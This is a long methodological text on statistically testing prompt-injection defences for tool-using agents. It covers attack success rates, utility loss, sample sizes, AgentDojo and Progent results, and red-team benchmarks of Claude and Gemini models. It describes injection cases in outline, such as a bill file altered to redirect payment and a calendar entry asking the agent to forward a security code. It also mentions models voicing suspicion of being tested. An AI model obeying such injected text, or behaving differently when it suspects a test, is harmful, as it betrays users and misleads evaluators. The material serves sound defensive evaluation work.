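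The normal approximation in these formulas becomes unreliable if only a few tasks change outcome, as Bowyer and colleagues also found for paired comparisons. One alternative is the paired score test that *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used on 542 programming tasks with a 3-point margin. For two model sizes, the p-value was 0.051 after a correction for testing several sizes, so neither passes at the 5% level.

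### Why both tests can use the 5% level

The joint hypothesis passes only if the ASR bound is below τ and the limit on the loss is below δ. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Each part is tested at the 5% level, and *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* explains, citing Berger, that no further correction is necessary. If the joint hypothesis is false, at least one part is false, and the test of that part will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other test to pass as well cannot make a false pass more likely.

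A correction for multiple comparisons would be necessary if passing either test were enough. Two independent tests at the 5% level have a 9.8% chance of at least one false positive, as *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* calculates for clinical trials. A vendor who ran both tests and advertised whichever one passed would have that error rate.

Requiring a defence to pass both tests makes good defences fail more often. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a defence that is as good as the tester assumed, such a defence will pass both only 64% of the time. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives the same figure for drug trials that must show two separate effects. Each test needs about 89% power to bring the joint power back to 80%. For the bill-payment assistant, that means about 500 benign tasks instead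 of 370 if the true loss is zero, and about 310 attacked cases instead of 234 if the true ASR is 2%.

A deployment that also needs a limit on utility under attack requires a third test. Three independent tests, each with 80% power, all pass 51% of the time. The actual figure would differ somewhat, because ASR and utility under attack come from the same runs and are probably correlated.

### Cases that share a user task

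These sample sizes assume independent cases, but AgentDojo's 144 banking cases share only 16 user tasks, nine cases per task. If the agent handles one of those tasks in a way that happens to defeat injections, all nine attacks may fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one failed attack.

The design effect, a standard correction from survey sampling, estimates how much information is lost:

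```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Here m is the number of cases per task, and ρ measures how alike the results within a task are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different tasks) to 1 (always the same). If ρ were 0.2 in banking, the design effect would be 2.6, and 144 cases would carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Even with no failures, that would be just short of the 59 needed for "under 5%". Kaur warns that this adjusted number is only a rough guide and should not be used in the exact formula. She recommends reporting the exact bound for the actual count alongside one from a statistical model of the dependence.

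The size of the effect varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared sets of 100 school maths problems. The standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when 10 templates supplied 10 problems each. Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less alike than maths problems from the same template, so 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test and raised it by only 10% on another.

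If no attacks succeed, the results also can't be used to estimate ρ. The undefended runs can supply an estimate, since attacks do succeed there, although ρ might be different with the defence on. Qiu's results give some support for borrowing an estimate. Intervals widened with a ρ from earlier data contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the maths problems. Intervals from a common alternative, resampling templates from the test set itself, contained it only 85% of the time when there were ten templates.

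A more cautious method is to count user tasks instead of cases, and to treat a task as lost if any attack on it succeeds. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the share of tasks lost is 17% for the 16 banking tasks and 3.0% for all 97 AgentDojo tasks. This method still does not account for attacker goals shared between tasks, so adding new user tasks and new goals improves a test more than adding further combinations of the old ones.

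### Attempts and repeated runs

All of an attacker's attempts on one case count as a single trial. Suppose a red team makes ten attempts on each of 20 cases and none succeeds. The hypothesis concerns whether an attack succeeds within ten attempts on a case, so the sample size is 20 and the upper bound on the attack success rate is 13.9%. Treating the attempts as 200 independent trials would wrongly lower the bound to 1.5%. Kaur makes the same point about human experts. Someone who sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first.

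Published reports do not always make the unit of analysis clear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But the developers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what a user would experience.

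Repeated runs can make a small test on benign tasks more precise. Part of the 15% that changed outcome may reflect chance variation between runs rather than the defence. The tester can run each task several times with and without the defence, then compare the average results for each task. Miller calculates that, for one plausible set of assumptions and 198 questions, going from one run to ten would reduce the smallest difference a test could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

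How much repeated runs narrow the margin depends on the source of the variation. With 97 tasks and five runs of each, the 6.5-point margin would fall to 2.9 points if all the variation came from chance differences between runs. It would fall only to 5.0 points if half came from real differences in how the defence affects each task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation between runs was usually the larger part when comparing models on the same questions. That makes repetition worthwhile, but the comparisons were mostly between models, not between defended and undefended agents.

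Repeating the same tasks cannot make them more representative. Wang points out that only variation between runs matters if the claim is about one specific set of questions. A claim about "these 97 requests" therefore needs less data than a claim about "requests of this kind". A bank needs the broader claim because its customers will type new requests.

### Selected attacks and future attacks

Attackers try many injections and keep the best, which can make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose an attacker tries 50 injections on 20 cases each, and every injection has a true ASR of 5%. The chance that at least one succeeds in four or more cases, giving an apparent ASR of at least 20%, is about 55%. The tester has to rerun the chosen injection on cases not used in the search to measure its ASR fairly.

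This does not apply to repeated attempts at a case within the agreed budget, where any success counts. The undefended agent should face the same search and scoring, or the positive control will test a different attacker.

Developers can also benefit from selecting the best of several results. If a developer tries 20 configurations on separate sets of 59 cases, and each has a true ASR of 5%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will show no successful attacks. The developer should choose a configuration on development cases and then test only that one on new cases.

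None of these precautions extends the bound to attacks outside the test. The static attack never succeeded against PIGuard in AutoDojo's 389 cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.8% on its success rate if the cases were independent. AutoDojo's new injections reached 28.0%. Kaur shows that a clean result on one distribution of inputs does not limit the harm rate on another unless an assumption links the two. Testing more cases of the same kind reduces sampling error but does not make that assumption more plausible.

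### Setting τ and δ before the results

If the operator had not fixed δ in advance, a vendor who saw the 6.5-point margin in the example above could call a 7-point loss acceptable and announce a pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) bases a margin on either the smallest difference that matters in practice or a tolerance that someone has already stated. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration also requires margins for drug trials to be set in advance.

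For a tool-using agent, τ should be based on the cost of a successful attack and δ on the cost of lost work. With the invented figures used earlier and attacks on one task in 20, the defended assistant is worth running only if its ASR is below about 3%, so a τ of 5% would be too high. An operator who cannot estimate these costs could start from the maximum number of fraudulent payments and unpaid bills the bank would tolerate in a month.

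Another product's published ASR is a poor basis for τ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many ASR comparisons are between unlike quantities, so 5% in one test may be a much weaker result than 5% in another. If the operator uses data to choose a margin, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends choosing it on one part of the data and testing on the rest. A small budget is not a reason to relax δ. If the budget covers only 97 tasks, the tester should expect an undecided result or find a way to reduce the variation.

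The 5% error level is also a choice. Kaur considers someone who thinks deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. That person would need 915 clean cases to favour the lower rate, about three times the 299 that support "under 1%" at the 5% level.

Besides τ, δ and the error level, the written plan should fix the number of cases, the number of runs per task, how crashed runs are treated and the main attack budget. Without a fixed attack budget, a tester with results for one, ten and a hundred attempts could report whichever passes.

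### Pass, fail or undecided

A part fails only if its lower confidence bound is above τ or δ, because only then do the results show that the true value is beyond the threshold. A part that neither passes nor fails is undecided. For the bill-payment assistant, with 200 independent cases and τ at 5%, up to 4 successes are a pass, 5 to 15 are undecided, and 16 or more are a failure.

| | Permitting part passes | Permitting part undecided | Permitting part fails |
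|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocking part passes** | Supported for this attacker, budget and set of tasks | Undecided; test more benign tasks | Refuted; the defence costs too much utility |
| **Blocking part undecided** | Undecided; test more attacked cases | Undecided; test more of both | Refuted; the defence costs too much utility |
| **Blocking part fails** | Refuted; too many attacks succeed | Refuted; too many attacks succeed | Refuted on both counts |

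One failure is enough to refute the joint hypothesis, so the tester needs to correct for running two tests when declaring a failure. If a defence were exactly at both limits, two independent tests at the 5% level would wrongly refute the joint hypothesis up to 9.8% of the time. Declaring a failure only at the 2.5% level on each test keeps the total to about 5%.

The AgentDojo experiment by Mayoral-Vilches shows how these rules change the reading of real results. In one condition, the guard was a fast classifier built into the model. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 64 runs with the guard and 16 without it, while the agent completed 13 of 32 benign tasks with the guard and 23 without it. The upper bound on the attack success rate (ASR) is 13.7%, so the part of the claim about blocking attacks is undecided. Benign task completion fell by 31 percentage points, which is enough to fail a 5-point limit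 whichever individual tasks changed. It fails even at the 2.5% level if few tasks were completed only with the guard, so the claim is refuted on any likely pattern of changes.

The guard that used the model itself as the judge did much better, but its result is undecided on both attack success rate (ASR) and loss of benign tasks. Two attacks succeeded against it, which gives an ASR bound of 9.5%. It lost one benign task in 32, or 3 percentage points, but the upper limit on that loss is at least 8 points.

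The pattern guard had no failures in 64 runs, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 4.6%, so it appears to pass the blocking part. But those runs cover only 32 tasks, and counting tasks instead of runs raises the bound to 8.9%. Whether the guard passes therefore depends on whether runs of the same task are independent, and the test was too small to check that.

Adding cases to an undecided test until the defence passes makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a tester plans 59 cases, allowing no successful attacks, but after seeing one decides to extend the test to 93 cases, where one is allowed. Either rule alone would pass a defence with a true ASR of 5% less than 5% of the time, but together they would pass it about 7.5% of the time. The tester should either plan the extension in advance, with stricter limits at each stage, or run a new, larger test on fresh cases and use only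 that test for the verdict.

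## How red-team evaluations check the claim

A red-team evaluation has to check the runs as well as count the outcomes, because the statistical formulas give a result even if an injection never reached the agent or a script scored a theft as an ordinary payment.

### Four arms, in order

The tester runs the same agent on the same user tasks in four conditions, or arms:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
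| **Without the defence** | Benign utility of the baseline | ASR (the positive control) and utility under attack |
| **With the defence** | Benign utility and false-block rate | ASR and utility under attack |

Benign utility with and without the defence tests the permitting part of the joint hypothesis. The defended agent's ASR tests the blocking part, provided the positive control succeeds. A sensible order of work is:

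1. Freeze the system and the hypothesis. Write down the model version, system prompt, tools, defence settings, tasks, call labels, attacker, budget, τ and δ.
2. Run both undefended arms. If the agent can't do the tasks or the attack seldom works, change the test and freeze it again.
3. Check in the logs that the injected text reached the agent.
4. Run both defended arms with the same tasks and budget.
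5. Read the traces (the full records of what the agent read, wrote and called) and correct scoring errors in all four arms.
6. Rerun the test to see how much the results vary by chance.
7. Report both parts of the hypothesis, with the counts from every arm.

Running the undefended arms first lets the tester repair a bad test before anyone knows whether the repair helps the defence. However, the company hosting the model may change it between the early and late runs, so the tester should repeat some undefended runs alongside the defended ones.

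### Whether the attack had a chance

An attack can fail on the undefended agent because the agent cannot carry out the attacker's goal. The tester can check for this by giving the agent that goal as a direct request. When Narisetty and colleagues did this with a small model in AgentDojo's workspace environment, the model could achieve only three of the six goals, so no wording could have made the attacks with the other three goals succeed.

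The agent may also never open the altered file. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* assumes the worst case, in which the model always retrieves the injected text. When evaluating its browser agent, Anthropic instead counts only the attacks that the model encountered, because different models take different routes through a website.

Suppose a test of the bill-payment assistant has 200 attacked cases. The assistant opens the altered file in 120 of them and pays the attacker in six. The ASR is 3% over all cases and 5% over the 120 in which the assistant read the injection. An operator can use the 3% to estimate losses, while the 5% shows how well the assistant resists an injection it has read.

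Comparing the defended and undefended arms only on attacks the agent encountered can mislead. If the defence stops the agent from opening some files, the remaining cases may be easier or harder than the full set in the undefended arm. Evaluators should therefore calculate the main attack success rate (ASR) over all cases and report the share of injections that reached the agent in each arm.

### Errors that only the traces reveal

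An automatic score can count good work as failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a benchmark task in which a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline forbids such changes, so the correct answer was meant to be a refusal. The model instead upgraded the cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flights, which the rules allowed for the new cabin. The benchmark scored this as a failure. In a test of a defence, this kind of scoring error would mostly cancel out if it occurred both with and without the defence. If the defence led the agent to approach the task differently, the error might occur in only one of the two conditions and look like a gain or loss of utility.

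Attack scores can also be wrong. In its browser test, Anthropic uses a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether an attack succeeded. The judge misses almost no successes but sometimes reports a false one, so the measured ASR tends to be too high. This error is cautious when testing the defended agent but dangerous in the positive control. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of failed attacks, an attack that never worked would appear to have an ASR of 3%.

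Evaluators also need to check whether a higher score means better or worse security. AgentDojo's "security" value, for example, is true when the attack has succeeded, so it is easy to misread. Narisetty and colleagues confirmed its meaning partly by noting that it fell when they switched the defence on, but that check is only valid if the defence works. They also read a trace in which the agent ignored an injection and the software recorded a failed attack, which is better evidence.

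Traces can also show that an agent suspects a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises an artificial mailbox might be unusually careful with it. A tester can report how often the agent voiced suspicion in each arm, and whether attacks failed more often when it did. More realistic files and accounts would be a better remedy, since a model may suspect a test without saying so.

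### The Progent reproduction

A 2026 reproduction of Progent, the defence that checks tool calls against privilege rules, shows what happens when some of these steps are missing. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They work for a security vendor, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

The evaluation paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every injected goal. With AgentDojo's usual goals, that makes 72 cases in banking, 40 in Slack and 48 in workspace. The travel environment was left out because the small model got stuck in very long loops there. Qwen also wrote and updated Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers had used the much stronger GPT-4o for this.

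The experiment tested three conditions, three times each: AgentDojo's standard attack with no defence, the same attack against Progent, and an adaptive attack against Progent. The adaptive attack tried to make the model that writes Progent's rules permit the attacker's tool call.

| Environment | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
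|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The utility figures with Progent are for the standard attack. Under the adaptive attack, mean utility was slightly lower, at 25.8%.

The Workspace results cannot show whether a defence blocks the attack, because the attack failed there every time even without one. Narisetty and colleagues found that the injections did reach the agent. In one task, the user asked how many appointments were in the calendar on a certain day. A calendar entry contained an instruction to forward a security code, but the agent only answered the user's question. They suggest that the small model tends to stay in "answer-mode" when a task only involves reading.

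Including workspace lowers the defended mean ASR from about 6.3% to 4.2%, below the example limit of 5%. The claim that Progent cut the ASR sixfold still holds, because workspace's ASR is zero with and without Progent, so including it lowers both means by the same proportion.

In the banking and Slack suites combined, attacks succeeded in between five and six of the 112 cases per run on average. The upper bound on the attack success rate is roughly 10%, which is too high for a pass, so the blocking part of the claim is undecided. Accounting for the 16 user tasks that the 112 cases share would raise the bound further. Including the workspace cases lowers it to about 7%, which is still too high.

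The published error margins look much tighter than this. The reported mean ASR under the adaptive attack is 2.6% ± 0.04 points, but that margin reflects only the spread between three repeats of the same cases. The spread is also small by coincidence. The figures fit two runs with two successes in banking and two in Slack, and a third with four in banking and one in Slack, so the changes nearly cancel in the average.

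The experiment cannot settle the permitting part of the claim because it included no runs without attacks, either with or without Progent. Utility under attack is not a substitute for those runs. Banking utility under attack was 31.9% both with and without Progent, which could mean that Progent disrupted nothing, or that it rescued some tasks from the attacker and broke about as many others.

The Workspace results are more informative because the undefended agent resisted every attack there, so Progent had no hijackings to prevent. Utility still fell by almost 28 points, most likely because Progent blocked legitimate tool calls. However, the injected text may have caused the small model, Qwen, to write bad rules. In AutoDojo's tests on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Progent reduced benign utility by only 3.5 points. Much of the loss in the reproduction may therefore come from using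 Qwen to write the rules. A run without injected text would have helped to show whether it did.

The missing arms, which have no attack, would have needed only 24 runs per repeat, one for each user task, compared with 160 in each attacked arm. Twenty-four tasks are far too few to confirm a loss below 5 points, but they could have been enough to detect a loss as large as the one in workspace.

The blocking part of the joint hypothesis therefore remains undecided, and the permitting part has not been tested. Narisetty and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, report the fall in utility, and note that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

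### What repeated attempts measure

The reproduction gave the attacker one attempt per case with each attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, allows more than one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* confirms that the figures quoted earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred) come from a Gray Swan benchmark. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, takes them from a chart in Anthropic's launch announcement.

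Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to coding environments, but the system card from Anthropic describes two separate tests. One is Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark for tool use, which has the budgets of one, ten and a hundred attempts. Its attacks come from a public arena in which thousands of experienced red-teamers try to break leading models, and Gray Swan selected ones that had worked on several models. The other test, for coding, uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that revises its attacks in response to the model. The coding results are much lower:

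| Model and setting | ASR, 1 attempt | ASR, 200 attempts | ASR if 200 attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | over 99% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard thinking | 29.9% | 87.5% | over 99% |

The last column assumes that every attempt on every case has the same chance of success. The measured rates are all lower than the rates in that column. The benchmark's measured rates were also lower than independent attempts would give, which is about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

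The assumption fails because some cases are easier to attack than others. If an attempt on case i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and attempts on the same case are independent, then

```
ASR within k attempts = average over all cases of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k
```

Two hypothetical defences show how much the spread of pᵢ matters. With the first, every attempt on every case has a 5% chance of success. With the second, attacks always succeed on 5% of the cases and never on the rest. Both have an ASR of 5% with one attempt per case, but after a hundred attempts per case the ASR is 99% for the first and still 5% for the second. An operator would much prefer the second, because they may be able to find the vulnerable cases and forbid the actions involved.

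A simple model fits the Opus 4.5 series surprisingly well. It assumes that 63% of cases are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and that these attacks never succeed on the other 37%. It predicts ASRs of 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. If the model is roughly right, nearly all the vulnerable cases had been compromised by the hundredth attempt, and more attacks of the same kind would have achieved little. A new kind of attack might still succeed on the remaining 37%.

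The close fit is weak evidence because the model has two adjustable numbers and only three figures to match. The same model fits Google's Gemini 3 Pro less well, predicting 71% after ten attempts when the chart shows 60.7%. For Gemini, the cases probably range more gradually from easy to hard.

If an attacker learns from each failure, the chance of success on a case can rise with every attempt, and the measured attack success rate (ASR) could exceed the rate predicted for independent attempts. The gap between the two rates is not evidence that attackers run out of ideas. A useful report gives the ASR at several budgets and the number of cases in which the attack succeeded at each.

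### What developers and competitions report

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind researchers built an automated attacker to test Gemini as an agent that reads emails and calendar entries. For each scenario, they created 2,000 synthetic conversations containing a private detail, such as a passport number. They developed injections on some of the conversations and tested them on 500 others. An attack counted as successful only if the model made a correctly formed call that would send the detail to the attacker.

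Three search methods generated the injections. Two could use the probabilities the model assigned to its outputs, and the third could use only the outputs. Each search step used 25 to 50 queries. Against Gemini 2.0 with no added defence, at least one method succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario.

The researchers reported whichever injection did best on the test conversations, which favours the attacker slightly. Each method produced fewer than 20 injections. If 20 injections all had a true attack success rate of 70%, the best would appear about 4 percentage points better than it was, too little to affect the conclusion.

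This part of the study is a strong positive control, not a test of a defence. The researchers also state that they could train Gemini to resist attacks without noticeably harming its performance on other tasks. General performance is a different measure from benign utility on tasks like AgentDyn's, where a file contains instructions that the agent should follow.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with and without the safeguards it uses in products, but only under attack. In the computer-use test, the Shade attacker got 200 attempts per case. With standard thinking, the attack success rate was 28.6% without safeguards and 14.3% with them. With extended thinking, no attack succeeded even without safeguards, so that setting can't be used to measure their effect.

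The test probably had very few cases, because every ASR at 200 attempts matches a whole number of cases out of 14. If there were 14, the safeguards reduced the successes from four to two, and a measured ASR of zero would put an upper bound of 19% on the true rate. For Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the ASR rose from 85.7% to 92.9% with the safeguards, which would be a difference of one case.

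Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did worse than Opus 4.5 in a similar setting. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 78.6% within 200 attempts on a graphical interface with extended thinking, and 57.1% with safeguards. The rate for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had been zero. The newer model may be weaker there, but the attacks may also have been stronger, since Anthropic had promised to develop better ones after the Opus 4.5 result. In a constrained coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts.

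Attack success rates were lower by July 2026. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, about the same as GPT-5.5. The higher rates for other models suggest that Opus 5's low rates were not simply due to weak attacks, but they can't show which feature of Opus 5 made the difference.

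The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, which would meet a 5% limit for that attacker. Calling the problem solved is a much broader claim, because it also covers attackers who were not in the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. It also describes tests of the agent on security work, in which Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate tasks more often than any other model compared and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so they don't measure how much legitimate work the safeguards block.

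Public challenges can attract more attackers than a company employs. Willison (2026) describes one in which anyone could email an agent running on Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The agent's instructions forbade it to reveal credentials, run commands or alter its own files in response to an email. An agent that ignored all its email would have done equally well, and Willison reports no measure of useful work. Google suspended the agent's email account because of the volume of messages, so some attacks may not have arrived. The attempts also all had the same target, so they are not 6,000 independent cases.

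| Evaluation | Attacker | Budget | Result | Legitimate work measured with the same safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, undefended | Three automated searches | Best of fewer than 20 injections per search | Over 70% in every scenario for at least one search | No safeguards in this test |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | Fixed attacks from a public arena | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% | No |
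| Opus 4.5, computer use, standard thinking, with safeguards | Shade, adaptive | 1 and 200 attempts | 0.32% and 14.3% | No |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | Gray Swan's attacks | 1 and 15 attempts | 0.2% and 2.0% | None given with the result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 attempts | 20.0% | None given with the result |
| Opus 4.6, email challenge | Members of the public | 6,000 attempts in total | No leak | None given with the result |

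These percentages do not form a ranking, because the attackers, budgets and tasks differ. Only the two IPI rows share a benchmark.

Government institutes also test leading models. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute was one of three outside organisations that examined the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. An operator can use such a test to judge a defence only if the institute publishes the attacker, the attack budget and the results on benign tasks for the same configuration.

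Developers already know how to measure both whether a defence stops misuse and whether it impairs legitimate use. In a test of malicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts and 61 legitimate or borderline ones ten times each, with and without two protective additions to the prompt. For Opus 4.5, the additions raised refusals of malicious prompts from 77.8% to 97.4%. Success on the other prompts also rose, from 93.1% to 96.5%. The test covered malicious users, not injections, but the same design would work for injections.

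More recently, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks of cybersecurity and biology requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. It described the safeguards as equally robust, but the claim includes no figure for robustness. The drop in blocks also doesn't show that the false-block rate fell, because Fable 5.1 may have been right to block some of the requests that Fable 5.2 allowed. To check, evaluators have to label a sample of the requests.

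### A report on the bill-payment assistant

A complete report can fit on one page. All figures in this example for the bill-payment assistant are invented. The sample sizes follow the earlier calculations for τ = 5% and δ = 5 points.

| Item | Bill-payment assistant (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | ASR below 5%, and a loss of benign utility below 5 points |
| System | One dated model version, system prompt and defence configuration, frozen before the test |
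| Tester | An outside team with no stake in the defence |
| Attacker | Can add text to the bill file; knows the tools and the defence; sees the account record after each attempt |
| Budget | Ten attempts per case, stopping at the first theft |
| Tasks | 500 benign requests and 311 attacked cases, each with its own bill |
| Benign utility | 420 of 500 without the defence (84.0%), 411 of 500 with it (82.2%) |
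| Changed outcomes | 33 tasks lost and 24 gained with the defence |
| Loss of benign utility | 1.8 points; upper limit 4.3 points |
| False-block rate | 17 of 1,412 in-scope calls (1.2%) |
| Confirmation rate | 24 requests in 500 sessions; the simulated user approved all of them |
| Positive control | 134 thefts in 311 cases without the defence (43.1%) |
| ASR with the defence | 6 thefts in 311 cases (1.9%); upper bound 3.8% |
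| Utility under attack, first attempt | 187 of 311 without the defence (60.1%), 241 of 311 with it (77.5%) |
| Delivery | The agent opened the altered file in 309 cases without the defence and 307 with it |
| Trace review | Reviewers read every apparent theft and 100 other runs; they corrected two scores, and the counts above include the corrections |
| Successful attacks | Four replaced the payee on a bill from a new company; two added a false late fee |
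| Rerun | 5 thefts in 311 cases and a loss of 1.4 points; the plan based the verdict on the first run |
| Verdict | Both parts pass: the claim is supported for this attacker, budget and set of tasks |
| Not tested | Bills in other languages, scanned bills, human attackers, and the agent's own errors |
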